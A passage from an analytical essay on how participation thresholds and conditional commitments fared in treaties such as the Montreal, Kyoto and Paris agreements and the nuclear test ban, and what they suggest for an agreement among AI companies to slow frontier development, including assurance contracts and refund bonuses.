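The original treaty was modest. The Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer* reported that the United States had asked for a 95 per cent cut by the end of the century and got 50. Developing countries received a ten-year exemption, and the Soviet Union could still finish factories already under construction. Gallagher (1992), in *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law*, observed that the treaty had not halted ozone loss by 1990. That year the members agreed to end CFC production altogether and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. The list of controlled chemicals grew from eight to more than 90, and every country eventually joined. By starting with a treaty that most major producers could accept, the negotiators created a group of countries that could tighten it later.

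### Kyoto: how an American refusal gave Russia a veto

The Kyoto Protocol's duties were harder to meet than Montreal's, and it had no trade restrictions. It set legally binding caps on most industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012, which together were about 5 per cent below the 1990 level. Developing countries had no caps. Article 25 kept Montreal's combination of a minimum number of countries and a minimum share. The treaty would take effect 90 days after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

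The United States, the largest emitter, accounted for 36.1 per cent, so any threshold above 63.9 per cent would have given it a veto, which it would probably have used. Five months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that bound industrialised countries but not developing ones. President Clinton's government signed the protocol in 1998 but never asked the Senate to approve it, and President Bush rejected it in March 2001.

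Under Kyoto's 55 per cent threshold, no single country could block the treaty at first, because that took more than 45 per cent of the emissions counted. Once the United States refused to join, the remaining countries had only 8.9 percentage points to spare.

| Industrialised countries taking part | Share of 1990 carbon dioxide emissions (%) |
|---|---|
| All | 100.0 |
| All except the United States | 63.9 |
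| All except the United States and Australia | 61.8 |
| All except the United States, Australia and Russia | 44.4 |

Russia's 17.4 per cent was now indispensable. Japan, with 8.5 per cent, fell just short of a veto, but it could block the treaty together with either Canada or Australia. All of these countries used their new bargaining power. At talks in Bonn in July 2001, Japan won the right to count towards its target up to 13 million tonnes of carbon a year absorbed by managed forests, and Canada won the same right for up to 12 million. Russia got 17.6 million tonnes in Bonn and then pressed for more. In Marrakesh that November, the other countries raised its allowance to 33 million.

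Fifty-five countries had ratified the treaty by May 2002. The European Union and Japan ratified within the next two weeks. Australia announced in June that it would not ratify, and Canada ratified in December. The total was then about 44 per cent, and only Russia or the United States could bring it to 55 per cent.

Russia already stood to gain from the treaty. Kyoto capped Russia's emissions at their 1990 level, but they had fallen by about a third when the Soviet economy collapsed, so Russia could sell its unused allowance to countries above their caps. The American refusal to join made Russia's ratification necessary for the treaty to take effect, but it also reduced what Russia could earn by joining, because Americans would have been the most important buyers. This helps explain why Russia held out for something else.

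In May 2004 the European Union agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. As part of the deal, the Union dropped its demand that the gas company Gazprom give up its export monopoly, and Russia promised to raise gas prices gradually for its own industry. President Putin said the same day that the Union's flexibility would help Russia's attitude to the Kyoto treaty, and that Russia would move faster towards ratifying it. Russia ratified in November, and the treaty took effect on 16 February 2005. Russia might have ratified without the trade deal, but it would have had much less leverage if the other countries had not needed it to ratify.

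Barrett's renegotiation argument fits part of this history. Without waiting for Russia, the European Union passed a law in 2003 to set up its own market in emission permits, and it opened the market on 1 January 2005, six weeks before Kyoto took effect. Russia could see that Europe would limit its emissions anyway, so it had little reason to fear that refusing to ratify would send everyone back to unlimited emissions. The threshold gave Russia power over the treaty but no reason to join, so the Europeans had to offer one separately.

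Every country that remained bound by a Kyoto emissions cap through 2012 met it, though nine needed to buy credits to do so. World emissions kept rising because the two largest emitters, China and the United States, had no binding caps. Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, and Japan and Russia declined caps for a second period, from 2013 to 2020. The amendment that created that period needed acceptance by three-quarters of the members and took effect on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

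### Paris: a threshold that was cheap to meet

After Kyoto, governments moved away from binding short-term targets. Narita and Wagner (2017) took this change as the starting point for their model in *Strategic uncertainty, indeterminacy, and the formation of international environmental agreements*. Under the Paris Agreement, every country, rich or poor, is expected to set its own target and submit a new one every five years. Countries must report on their progress and take domestic measures towards their targets, but the agreement does not oblige them to reach those targets.

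Article 21 of the Paris Agreement uses Kyoto's two numbers, 55 countries and 55 per cent, but it counts greenhouse gas emissions from the whole world. Instead of a single baseline year, the official list used the most recent figures each country had reported by the day of adoption, which were for 2005 in China's case and 2013 in the United States'. On that list China had 20.1 per cent of world emissions and the United States 17.9 per cent, so neither could block the agreement alone. If both had refused, the rest of the world would have had about 62 per cent, and Russia, with 7.5 per cent, could then have held up the agreement as it had held up Kyoto.

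Only 24 countries, with about 1 per cent of emissions, had joined the Paris Agreement by the beginning of September 2016. On 3 September, the day before the G20 summit in Hangzhou, Presidents Obama and Xi presented their countries' ratifications together, and the total share of emissions rose to 39 per cent. Another 31 countries joined on one day later that month, and India followed on 2 October. The European Union normally ratifies such treaties together with all its members, but its ministers let those that were ready go ahead. Seven members and the Union itself joined on 5 October, which took the total past the required 55 per cent. The agreement came into force 30 days later, on 4 November.

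China and the United States joined the Paris Agreement at the same time, so neither had to risk going first, which also made the rest of the threshold easy to reach. That risk was small anyway, because the agreement committed them to little.

The ten-party example shows why joining a treaty requires little of parties that set their own targets. Suppose each party can cut its emissions in small steps, every step gives all ten parties a benefit of 1, and each step costs more than the last. A party that chooses its own target will take every step that costs it less than 1, as it would without a treaty. The group would gain from every step that costs less than 10, so a treaty is needed for the steps that cost between 1 and 10. A party that sets its own target can leave all of those out. It then gains nothing by free-riding, so the threshold has no free-riding to deter.

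Actual governments may promise more than this, because of pressure from voters or other governments. But in the decision that adopted the Paris Agreement, governments acknowledged that the first round of targets would lead to emissions of 55 billion tonnes in 2030, while keeping warming below 2°C called for about 40 billion. Harstad (2018) modelled bargaining in which each country makes a pledge and the others then review it, and found that the pledges are collectively inefficient. His model can still explain the move from Kyoto to Paris, because it treats participation and enforcement as part of the same choice.

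Light duties also made it easier for governments to join despite opposition in their legislatures. A treaty with binding caps would have needed approval from two-thirds of the American Senate, which had already rejected the idea unanimously. On the last day in Paris, American lawyers objected to a sentence saying that developed countries "shall" set economy-wide targets for cutting emissions, and the organisers changed the word to "should", which allowed Obama to join on his own authority.

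A US president could join the Paris Agreement by acting alone, and a later president could withdraw the same way. President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave. Under Article 28, a country must wait three years after joining before it can give notice, and then another year before it is out, so the withdrawal took effect only in November 2020. President Biden rejoined in February 2021. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026 (Zaelke, *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice*).

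Each withdrawal ended the United States' duties to set targets and report on them, and American payments to the main international climate fund also stopped. The agreement stayed in force for everyone else, and no other country followed the United States out the first time. The American share of emissions, 17.9 per cent, had helped to meet the 55 per cent threshold for starting the agreement, but the agreement would continue even if members' share fell below that level. Under the general law of treaties, a treaty does not end merely because it loses the number of members it needed to begin. Paris members therefore had an assurance that others would start with them, but not that they would stay. That may not matter much for duties as light as theirs, but it would matter a great deal to an AI company that had given up a lead.

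### How much of the result was due to the threshold

| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Criterion** | 11 ratifications and two-thirds of world consumption | 55 countries and 55% of industrialised countries' carbon dioxide | 55 countries and 55% of world greenhouse gases |
| **Baseline year** | 1986 | 1990 | Latest figures reported by adoption |
| **Pivotal parties** | European Community and its members | Russia, once the United States refused | China and the United States for momentum, European Union for the last few points |
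| **Months from adoption to entry into force** | 15.5 | 86 | 11 |
| **Depth of obligation** | Binding 50% cut, later a full phase-out | Binding caps, about 5% below 1990 overall | Self-set targets with no duty to reach them |

The months only partly reflect how hard each threshold was to reach, because Montreal started on the earliest date its clause allowed. The percentages don't measure difficulty, since Montreal required the highest share of the three and reached it more than five years faster than Kyoto. What countries had to do after joining, and what they lost by staying out, evidently mattered more than the percentage required.

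The Montreal Protocol's threshold probably affected when countries joined more than whether they joined. The rush of ratifications in December 1988 suggests that governments were working to the deadline, although some may have needed that long to pass the necessary laws. Membership eventually included every country, whereas free-rider models would predict that it would stop at around two-thirds of consumption. Trade limits and cheap substitutes explain that growth better than the threshold does. It is hard to say which of the two mattered more, because members never had to apply the trade limits, so there is little evidence of how well the threat of them worked.

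Kyoto relied more heavily on its threshold, because the treaty imposed costly duties and did nothing to deter countries from staying out. The threshold gave willing countries some protection. Japan and Canada could ratify in 2002 knowing that the treaty would not bind them to its caps if Russia refused. But the threshold could not attract a country that preferred no treaty, and the United States stayed out throughout. It also let Russia demand concessions in return for ratifying. A higher threshold would have let the United States block the treaty, and a much lower one would have let it start without Russia but with caps on less than half of industrialised countries' emissions. Negotiators can anticipate this problem by working out who could block a treaty once the most likely refuser has left, as well as who could block it while every country is still taking part.

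The Paris Agreement's threshold did little beyond giving governments a target to hurry towards. They had reason to hurry because only members could take decisions at the first meeting of the parties, in November 2016, and because an agreement in force before Obama left office would bind his successor for four years. Nearly every country was willing to join because the agreement required little of them.

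Of these three treaties, Paris got wide participation by asking for little, and Montreal got it by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. Montreal's members could also deepen their commitments as substitutes improved. Under Paris, each new target should go further than the last, but there are no trade limits to keep countries in as their targets become more expensive. An agreement in which every AI company announced its own pace would resemble Paris, and could reach almost any threshold without slowing anyone much. If the companies instead agreed to a deep slowdown, with no cheap substitute for the capabilities they gave up, their agreement would be closer to Kyoto unless they could also penalize companies that stayed out.

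## Conditions that were never met, and a test for new ones

The Kyoto Protocol eventually met its participation threshold because Russia wanted something that the protocol's supporters could give. Governments have made other promises on conditions that nobody has met. Those conditions failed for different reasons, which together suggest what a promise about AI must specify before anyone can hold whoever made it to it.

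### The test ban treaty and its 44 names

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 outlaws all nuclear explosions. It will enter into force 180 days after 44 listed states have ratified it, according to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the CTBTO, the organisation preparing to run the treaty. The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will says these states had nuclear power or research reactors during the negotiations. Under this condition, the ban would cover almost every state capable of building a bomb, but any of the 44 can keep it from entering into force by not ratifying.

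The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine that are missing:

| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Signed but never ratified | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, United States |
| Ratified, then revoked its ratification in 2023 | Russia |
| Never signed | India, North Korea, Pakistan |

Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026, but this brought the treaty no closer to taking effect because Tonga is not on the list. Russia's reversal raised the number of listed states still missing from eight to nine. Russia presented the step as matching the American position, and *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that Moscow blames the United States for the treaty's failure to take effect. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation,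 an American research group, has published the view that China would probably ratify if the United States did. If that is right, the two countries are waiting for each other much as the AI companies are. Even if both ratified and Russia ratified again, six listed states would still be missing.

The signatories started building the system that checks for explosions without waiting for the threshold to be met. They set up a preparatory commission in November 1996, and its staff started work four months later. By the end of 2025, the commission had certified 293 of the 321 planned monitoring stations, which detect shock waves in the ground, sea and air and sample the air for radioactive material. China has not ratified the treaty but hosts several of the stations, including one certified in 2025.

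Countries have also mostly stopped testing. They have set off fewer than 12 nuclear explosions in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945. The treaty doesn't fully explain this, since the United States carried out its last test in 1992, four years before the treaty existed. Still, every government that has considered testing since then has faced a near-universal norm against it and a good chance of detection.

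The signatories cannot inspect a suspicious site. In 2026 the United States alleged that China had conducted a very small nuclear explosion at its old test site, Lop Nur, in June 2020. China denies testing, and the seismic data are inconclusive. President Trump has threatened to resume American tests "on an equal basis". In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, attributes the lack of inspections to the nine missing ratifications. The treaty cannot enter into force without them, and a lower threshold would have brought it into force years ago. Even then, inspectors would have no right to visit Lop Nur unless China had joined, because the treaty would allow inspections only on its members' territory.

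The provisional system is also vulnerable because it has to last much longer than planned. Many stations are ageing, and the signatories froze the budget in cash terms for 2026 and 2027. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that money problems threaten the monitoring.

### The tax convention and its hidden veto

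The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has drafted a convention on taxing the largest multinational companies. The countries where a company has customers would share the right to tax a quarter of any profit it makes above 10 per cent of its revenue. For a company with €100 billion in revenue and €30 billion in profit, that would be €5 billion. In return, countries would give up their own taxes on digital services.

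The OECD's *Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One* requires 30 ratifications from states that together hold at least 600 points, but it does not name any state that must ratify. An annex assigns the points roughly according to where the affected companies have their headquarters.

| Jurisdiction | Points |
|---|---|
| United States | 486 |
| China | 94 |
| Hong Kong | 88 |
| France | 56 |
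| United Kingdom | 49 |
| Japan | 47 |
| Germany | 45 |
| Switzerland | 34 |
| Ten others together | 100 |
| **Total** | **999** |

Countries other than the United States have 513 points in total, 87 too few. A country needs more than 399 points to have a veto, and only the United States has that many. The veto comes from where the parent companies are based, so the rule sounds like an ordinary large majority in the OECD's plain-language summary, which describes it as 30 states with at least 60 per cent of the companies.

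Lowering the threshold to 513 would remove the American veto. But if the United States then stayed out, any of the other 17 jurisdictions that have points could block the convention, even Mexico or Saudi Arabia, which have two each. For the convention to start with neither the United States nor China, the threshold would have to fall to 419, and it could then start with well under half of the companies covered.

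The United States could also block the convention after ratifying it. Once enough states have joined, they must meet and vote on a starting date, and the vote again requires 600 points. If they can't agree, they meet again every six months. Members may withdraw after five years, and if the remaining members have fewer than 550 points, the convention ends. This protects members from having to carry on after a major departure, a protection the Paris Agreement lacks. But on the present figures, it would also let the United States end the convention by leaving.

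The United States has some reason to refuse. The Tax Foundation, an American research group, cites a congressional committee's estimates that about 70 per cent of the reallocated profits would come from American multinationals and that the US government would lose about $1.4 billion in a single year. Ratification would also need two-thirds of the Senate, according to the website OECD Pillars.

The drafters probably gave the United States this veto deliberately. France and Britain would have to abolish their digital services taxes, and they would have little reason to do so if the country where nearly half the companies are based stayed out. Some countries would also have to stop taxing the profit that moves elsewhere, or the companies would be taxed on it twice, and the United States would be one of the main countries asked to do so. The veto therefore reflects a real dependence on the United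 States, like Kyoto's dependence on Russia after the United States withdrew. A threshold based on shares of the world's AI compute could create a veto in the same way.

The convention's threshold has not yet been tested. Negotiators missed their deadline for agreeing on the text, although the OECD said at the time that they had settled the "vast majority" of issues (International Tax Review's *Amount A deadline passes without agreement*). In the autumn of 2026 the countries involved asked the OECD for a plan to continue the work (Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*). Many of them are meanwhile negotiating a separate tax treaty at the United Nations, with a protocol on cross-border services, including digital ones (Bajpai 2026, *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*).

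### The Hague clause and the uninvited belligerent

The Hague Convention of 1907 on land warfare set rules for the treatment of prisoners, civilians and occupied territory. Under its second article, these rules applied between members "only if all the belligerents are parties to the Convention". Lawyers call this a general participation clause. It could stop the rules from applying in any particular war, though it didn't delay the convention's start. If ten members were fighting each other and one non-member entered the war, the convention no longer bound any of the ten, even toward each other.

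The clause presumably reassured governments that they would never have to fight under rules an enemy could ignore. But it made the rules depend on which states were in the war, and nobody could know that in advance. Any state could become a belligerent by declaring war or being invaded, and so cancel protections for millions of people in other countries.

After the Second World War, German defendants at Nuremberg argued that the Hague rules had not bound Germany because some of the belligerents had never joined. The main tribunal and the later American tribunals all rejected this argument. One judgment, reproduced by the Mazal Library, held that the Hague convention had "become customary law" by 1939. Customary law consists of rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it, and it binds even states that have signed no treaty. Another, in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg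 Military Tribunal*, held that the rules on occupied territory had become binding on all nations.

The judges removed the condition only after the war, and only because armies and governments had accepted the rules for decades. AI developers have no comparable practice of slowing down that a court could turn into law. A ruling after the event would also do little for a company that had held back and lost its lead.

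Diplomats had already found a better solution in the 1929 Geneva Convention on prisoners of war, which stayed in force among its members even if another country in the war had not joined. This works for prisoners because an army can apply the rules to captives from one country without having to apply them to captives from another. It would not work for AI training, because a company that slows its development slows down relative to every rival, including those that haven't signed the agreement.

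### The European offer and the meaning of "comparable"

In 2007 the leaders of the European Union promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 20 per cent below their 1990 level by 2020, whatever other countries did. They offered to raise the cut to 30 per cent if others did enough. The European Commission (2009) repeated the offer before that year's climate conference in Copenhagen, on condition that other developed countries made "comparable reductions" and that the more advanced developing countries made "appropriate contributions".

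The offer did not define either phrase. Suppose a country's emissions rose 20 per cent between 1990 and 2005, and it promises to cut them to 20 per cent below the 2005 level. Its emissions would then be 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of the 1990 level. The country could claim a 20 per cent cut, while Europeans using their own 1990 baseline would count 4 per cent. Either side could get another answer by comparing the cost of the cuts or emissions per person. In May 2010 the Commission's staff published an *Analysis of options to move beyond 20% greenhouse gas emission reductions*, in which they also had to consider how unused Kyoto allowances and the rules for counting forests would affect other rich countries' targets.

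The Union also decided for itself whether its condition had been met. No other major industrial power matched the offer at Copenhagen, and the Commission stated in 2010 that the conditions had "not yet been met", according to EUbusiness. Connie Hedegaard, the climate commissioner, called the larger cut a political decision for European leaders "when the timing and the conditions are right", as reported by the environmental group Bellona. Germany, Poland and Italy opposed the larger cut. France's industry minister, who shared Germany's concerns about the Commission's proposal, said that Europe was ready for 30 per cent if other major economies made "comparable undertakings" (Terra Daily's *EU cools rhetoric on deeper unilateral emissions cuts*). A government that disliked the larger cut did not have to oppose it openly, because it could insist on the condition.

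Without a precise figure, no country could know what it had to do to obtain the extra European cut, so the offer gave it little reason to do more. But a figure would have shown other countries the least they could get away with, and the Union's own members might never have agreed on one. In November 2011 the offer was still open, and the Union's lead climate negotiator said that relaxing its conditions was "politically not on the cards" (Eco-Business' *EU 30 pct CO2 cut still on offer for climate talks*). The Union never formally adopted the higher target, though its emissions in 2020, a year of pandemic lockdowns, were just over 30 per cent below the 1990 level.

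### Five questions about a condition

A government or company that makes a conditional promise can avoid these failures, or at least foresee them, by asking who must act, what they must do and by when, who judges whether they have done it, and who can block it alone.

| | Test ban treaty | OECD convention | Hague clause | European offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must act?** | 44 listed states | Any 30 states with 600 points | Every state in the war | Other developed countries and the richer developing ones |
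| **By what act?** | Ratifying | Ratifying, then voting on a date | Joining the convention | "Comparable" and "appropriate" efforts |
| **Who judges?** | The UN, which records ratifications | The OECD, which records ratifications | The belligerents, and later the courts | The European Union itself |
| **By when?** | No date | No date | Whenever a war is under way | No date for others to act |
| **Who can block it alone?** | Any of the 44 | The United States | Any belligerent outside the convention | The European Union, and arguably any large economy |

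An attainable condition is one that identifiable parties could meet by known acts, that can be checked, that no unwilling party can block alone, and that has a deadline. Without a deadline, nobody can tell whether a condition is still pending or has failed. The test ban treaty meets the first three criteria very well, but after thirty years it has still not entered into force, because a single unwilling party can block it and it sets no deadline.

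Careful drafting can settle the first four questions, but sometimes not the fifth. When a single outsider can do the members enough harm, they have good reason to insist that everyone join, although this gives every party a veto. A promise that fails the test may therefore still be sincere, but someone else can prevent it from ever taking effect, and the promiser should not get credit for restraint in the meantime.

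### Two promises about AI

An American company or government might say "we will pause if China does". "China" could mean the Chinese government, the leading Chinese AI companies or everyone in the country with enough chips. "Pause" could mean an end to all training, to training runs above some size, or only to the release of new models. The promise includes no date. The party making it would presumably judge whether China had paused, perhaps relying on its government's intelligence agencies. A dispute might then resemble the one over Lop Nur, with one side alleging secret training, the other denying it, and nobody having the right to inspect.

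A better version would say that the company will not start any training run above a stated size for six months from 1 July, provided the Chinese government has issued a matching order by 1 June and inspectors named in advance can check both sides. This answers four of the questions, but China can still block the pause alone. A joint starting date would not change that if China thinks the pause would leave it permanently behind.

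Whether the promise needs a condition about China depends on how much restraint it offers. If Amodei is right that democracies can safely use up their lead, American companies need the condition only for a slowdown that goes beyond that lead. They could copy the one good feature of the European offer and split the promise into a modest slowdown that doesn't depend on China and a deeper one that does. The Europeans carried out their unconditional 20 per cent cut even though the conditions for the other 10 points were never met.

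The condition "We will pause if all frontier developers do" has the same weakness as the Hague clause. Nobody knows who will be a frontier developer next year, and a new company could leave the condition unmet just by becoming good enough to count as one. Anthropic's June pledge, which referred to developers "at or near" the frontier, leaves the same question open. One solution is to name the developers. The test ban treaty did this for states, but its list is fixed, and a fixed list of AI developers would go out of date much sooner. The OECD convention would update its points after a first review and then every five years. An AI agreement could do the same on a shorter schedule, so that everyone always knew whose signature counted.

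The word "all" is a bigger problem. Suppose there are ten frontier developers, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing. The chance that all ten agree is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 per cent. With 44 parties, as in the test ban treaty, it would be about 1 per cent. If any eight of the ten were enough, it would be about 93 per cent. In practice developers would influence each other, so these figures are only a rough guide, but requiring everyone to agree makes success much less likely even when nearly everyone is willing.

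Replacing "all" with "any eight of ten" would remove each developer's veto, but the condition could then be met without the two strongest companies, and the other eight might regret having signed. A workable condition for AI probably has to account for developers' importance as well as their number. Its drafters would then have to check whether any developer's share is large enough to block it, as one can with the OECD's points.

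### Does a threshold only give the excuse a number?

A sceptic might accept the five questions and still say that a threshold makes a better excuse than a vague promise. A company that doesn't intend to slow down could demand a threshold it expects others to miss, and then praise the agreement for years. It could also sign and never take the further step that would bind it.

The history of the test ban treaty supports this charge. In the negotiations, Britain, China and Russia pressed for a rule that the treaty could not take effect without India, Pakistan and Israel. India objected and blocked the text at the negotiating conference, so the treaty's supporters took it to the UN General Assembly. Thirty years later, China has not ratified the treaty it wanted India to join, and Russia has revoked its ratification. Five states have benefited from the reputation that comes with signing, while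 the treaty's inspectors have no right to visit them.

A leader can sign an agreement sincerely and still fail to get it ratified. President Clinton signed the treaty and asked the Senate to approve it, but the Senate refused. A chief executive who signed an AI agreement subject to board approval could face the same problem. If the board refused, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the executive had sincerely wanted approval or had signed expecting the refusal.

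A threshold at least lets people see who is holding things up. Nobody could say which country had failed to meet the European Union's condition, because nobody knew what it required. The nine states holding back the test ban are public knowledge, and at a conference in 2025 the treaty's supporters listed them and urged them to act. Publicity has not done much to end the refusals, though. In their declaration, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the supporters also regretted "the absence for many years of any further progress" among the nine.

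The rush of ratifications before Montreal's target date suggests that governments respond to deadlines. Europe's offer stayed open for more than four years, so a country lost nothing by waiting to see whether the Union would make the larger cut anyway. The OECD's negotiators had a deadline but kept talking after it passed. A deadline works only if something the holdouts dislike happens afterwards. American CFC makers had reason to want a treaty because domestic regulation was the likely alternative. AI companies might take a deadline seriously if their governments had already passed limits that would apply if no agreement were reached.

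Another remedy is to have some duties begin at signature. Under the general law of treaties, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose while deciding whether to ratify. The test ban's signatories went further by paying for the monitoring network and hosting its stations. An AI agreement could require every signer to admit outside evaluators and report its large training runs as soon as it signs, and delay only the slowdown until the threshold is met.

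These early duties would also help to show who was serious. In the ten-party example with a threshold of ten, a completed agreement is worth 5.5 to each party. Suppose that signing lowers a party's payoff by 0.5, even if the agreement never starts. A party that wants the agreement should sign if it thinks the chance of success is better than one in eleven (0.5 divided by 5.5). A party that never plans to go through with it loses 0.5 and gains only good publicity. If the early duties lowered the payoff by 3, however, even a sincere party would need to be about 55 per cent sure of success, and the fear of going first would return. Early duties therefore have to be light, but if they are light enough, a company may think the publicity worth the burden. They can also make ratification less urgent, since the United States and China already benefit from the test ban's monitoring network without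 having ratified.

Drafters can also make a threshold fall over time, so that a holdout can delay an agreement but not stop it for good. The OECD convention applies a similar idea to a later stage. After several years, its members would review how it was working. The review would count as a success, and the convention would extend to smaller multinationals, unless enough members objected in writing. At first, objections from 20 members with 600 points would be enough to prevent the extension. Two years later, it would take 25 members with 700 points, which would make it harder for a minority to hold out. Objections from a simple majority of members would be enough at either stage.

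A falling threshold can keep a party that opposes the agreement from blocking it, but it also encourages free riding. Suppose the threshold is ten in the first year and nine in the second, and each outsider lowers each member's payoff by 0.5. If one party would rather race, the other nine start a year late and get 4 each, instead of waiting forever. But a party that only wants a free ride now has a reason to wait too, because in the second year it can get 9 by staying out and only 5.5 by joining. A penalty like Montreal's trade limits, which cut the value of staying out to 4.5 in the earlier example, would give it a reason to sign in the first year. If each outsider instead lowered each member's payoff by 5, the nine would lose by starting without the tenth and should never agree to let the threshold fall. For AI developers, a falling threshold suits a modest slowdown with some penalty for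 staying out, but not a complete halt that a single outsider could exploit.

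## Assurance contracts: binding only if enough others sign

Only states can ratify treaties, but companies and private persons can put a participation threshold into a contract, which a court may then enforce. The sponsor of an assurance contract offers the same terms to everyone it hopes to recruit, stating what each signer must do, how many must sign and by what date. Those who accept sign the contract, and often also pay their contribution or a deposit they would lose if they broke the contract. After the deadline, someone the signers trust counts the signatures. If there are enough, everyone who signed must do what they agreed to. Otherwise the contract releases them and they get their money back. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter works this way, charging a project's backers only if the project reaches its target.

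### Wasted effort and free riding

The fear of going first and the temptation to free-ride are separate obstacles. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out the difference in 1967, and the philosopher David Schmidtz used it in *The Limits of Government* (1991) to ask which public goods people could provide by contract, without a state forcing them to pay.

*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) illustrates the point with a town that must raise a dike to six feet before a river floods. Someone who helps while the others stay at home loses 100, because a half-built dike doesn't stop the flood. If the others build it, a helper gets 900 and someone who stays at home gets 950. The mayor can remove the risk of losing 100 by announcing that work will start only if enough people turn up. People who dislike free riding and were only afraid of wasting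 their effort would then help. Selfish people would still stay at home for the extra 50, unless the mayor also announced that the work needs everybody.

Suppose five parties each value joint restraint at 8 and would give up 5 by holding back. The table shows what one party gets, depending on how many of the other four sign.

| Signatures needed | Others who sign | Refuse | Sign | Sign, with a bonus of 1 for failure |
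|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 0 to 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Five | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Four | 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Four | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Four | 4 | 8 | 3 | 3 |

If the contract binds only if all five parties sign, signing is never worse than refusing, and it is better when the other four have signed. But a party that expects someone else to refuse gains nothing by signing, so it may not bother.

Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, studied this problem for projects to which each person can give one fixed amount. They found that a refund keeps every stable outcome that exists without one and can add others. In the five-party example without a refund, a party that commits alone loses 5, so the only stable outcomes are that everyone joins or nobody does. With a refund, it is also stable for only three parties to sign, because none of the three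 would gain by withdrawing and neither of the other two could complete the contract alone. Of the 32 possible combinations of signers and refusers, 27 are stable, and the contract fails in 26 of those. With 25 parties, Tabarrok counted more than 33 million stable outcomes.

If signing has a small drawback, such as lawyers' fees or awkward questions from investors, most of these outcomes disappear, but "nobody signs" remains. If the drawback reduces a party's payoff by 0.1, that party should sign only if it thinks each of the others is more than about 43 per cent likely to sign.

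Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, reached a more hopeful result for a game in which people contribute any amount they like and get a refund if the total falls short. They showed that the outcomes of this game are exactly the "core", the outcomes that no group could improve on by itself. For the five parties, the total cost is 25 and the total value is 40, so if they could share out the cost, the agreement would succeed with any split that left nobody paying more than 8. The result excludes outcomes that rest on strategies no sensible player would choose, or that a small chance of mistakes would upset. It also assumes that everyone knows what the project is worth to everyone else, and AI developers know much less than that about each other.

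### Paying people for signing a contract that fails

Tabarrok's solution was a refund bonus, a payment to everyone who signed if the contract misses its threshold. He called the result a dominant assurance contract, because signing becomes a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do. As the last column of the table shows, when all five signatures are needed, a party that signs gets 1 instead of 0 if at least one other party refuses, and 3 instead of 0 if the other four sign. Even a party that is sure the contract will fail now has a reason to sign, so the contract no longer fails just because parties expect it to.

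If everyone reasons like this, the contract succeeds and nobody collects the bonus. Tabarrok compared the bonus to deposit insurance, which can prevent a bank run without ever paying out. In theory a tiny bonus is enough, though it has to exceed the cost of signing.

The bonus is less effective when the contract needs only four signatures and restraint by four is worth as much as restraint by five. Once four have signed, the fifth gets 8 by staying out and 3 by signing. The bonus doesn't change this, because signers receive it only if the contract fails. In Tabarrok's model, exactly four parties then sign, so the restraint still happens, but the model doesn't determine which party free-rides. If the five decide at the same time and each is equally likely to sign, then without a bonus each signs with a probability of about 71 per cent in equilibrium, and the contract succeeds 54 per cent of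 the time. A bonus of 1 raises the success rate only to 62 per cent.

The sponsor could demand five signatures anyway. But if the fifth party refused, the other four could sign a new contract and get 3 each. Barrett found the same weakness in treaties with high thresholds. Tabarrok noted that free riding disappears if the sponsor can keep non-signers from enjoying the result, as with a toll bridge. A company that didn't sign would still benefit from a safer world, but signers could give each other something else, such as shared safety research. In this example, that benefit would have to be worth more than 5 to the fifth party to persuade it to sign.

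Another problem is that the sponsor may not know how much each party values the project. Tabarrok considered a sponsor who knows only how values are distributed across a large group. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the project costs nothing to build, the most profitable contract requires about half the group to sign, and it fails half the time. The bonus must then be about as large as the price people pay when the contract succeeds. If the values cluster around the middle, the sponsor can require all 100 people in a group to sign, at a lower price, and succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such contracts can't raise much money under most realistic conditions, because it is hard to identify many people who value a project above some minimum. Frontier AI developers are easy to identify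 because there are few of them, but their values may differ widely.

### Who would pay, and who would want to collect

In Tabarrok's model, an entrepreneur offers the bonus. The entrepreneur charges each signer slightly less than the project is worth to them and keeps whatever is left after building it, so they can afford to risk paying the bonus. When AI companies slow down, there is no builder to pay and no such profit. A sponsor could charge a fee if the agreement succeeds, but the five parties gain only 3 each, or 15 in total, and each would resist giving up much of its gain.

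The parties can't easily fund the bonus themselves either. A party that plans to refuse won't contribute, so the signers would only be paying each other. A government could require each of the five to deposit 1, then return the deposits if the contract succeeded or divide them among the signers if it failed, so that a party that refused would lose its deposit. This would probably work better than a voluntary bonus, but it taxes refusal and needs a government with power over all five.

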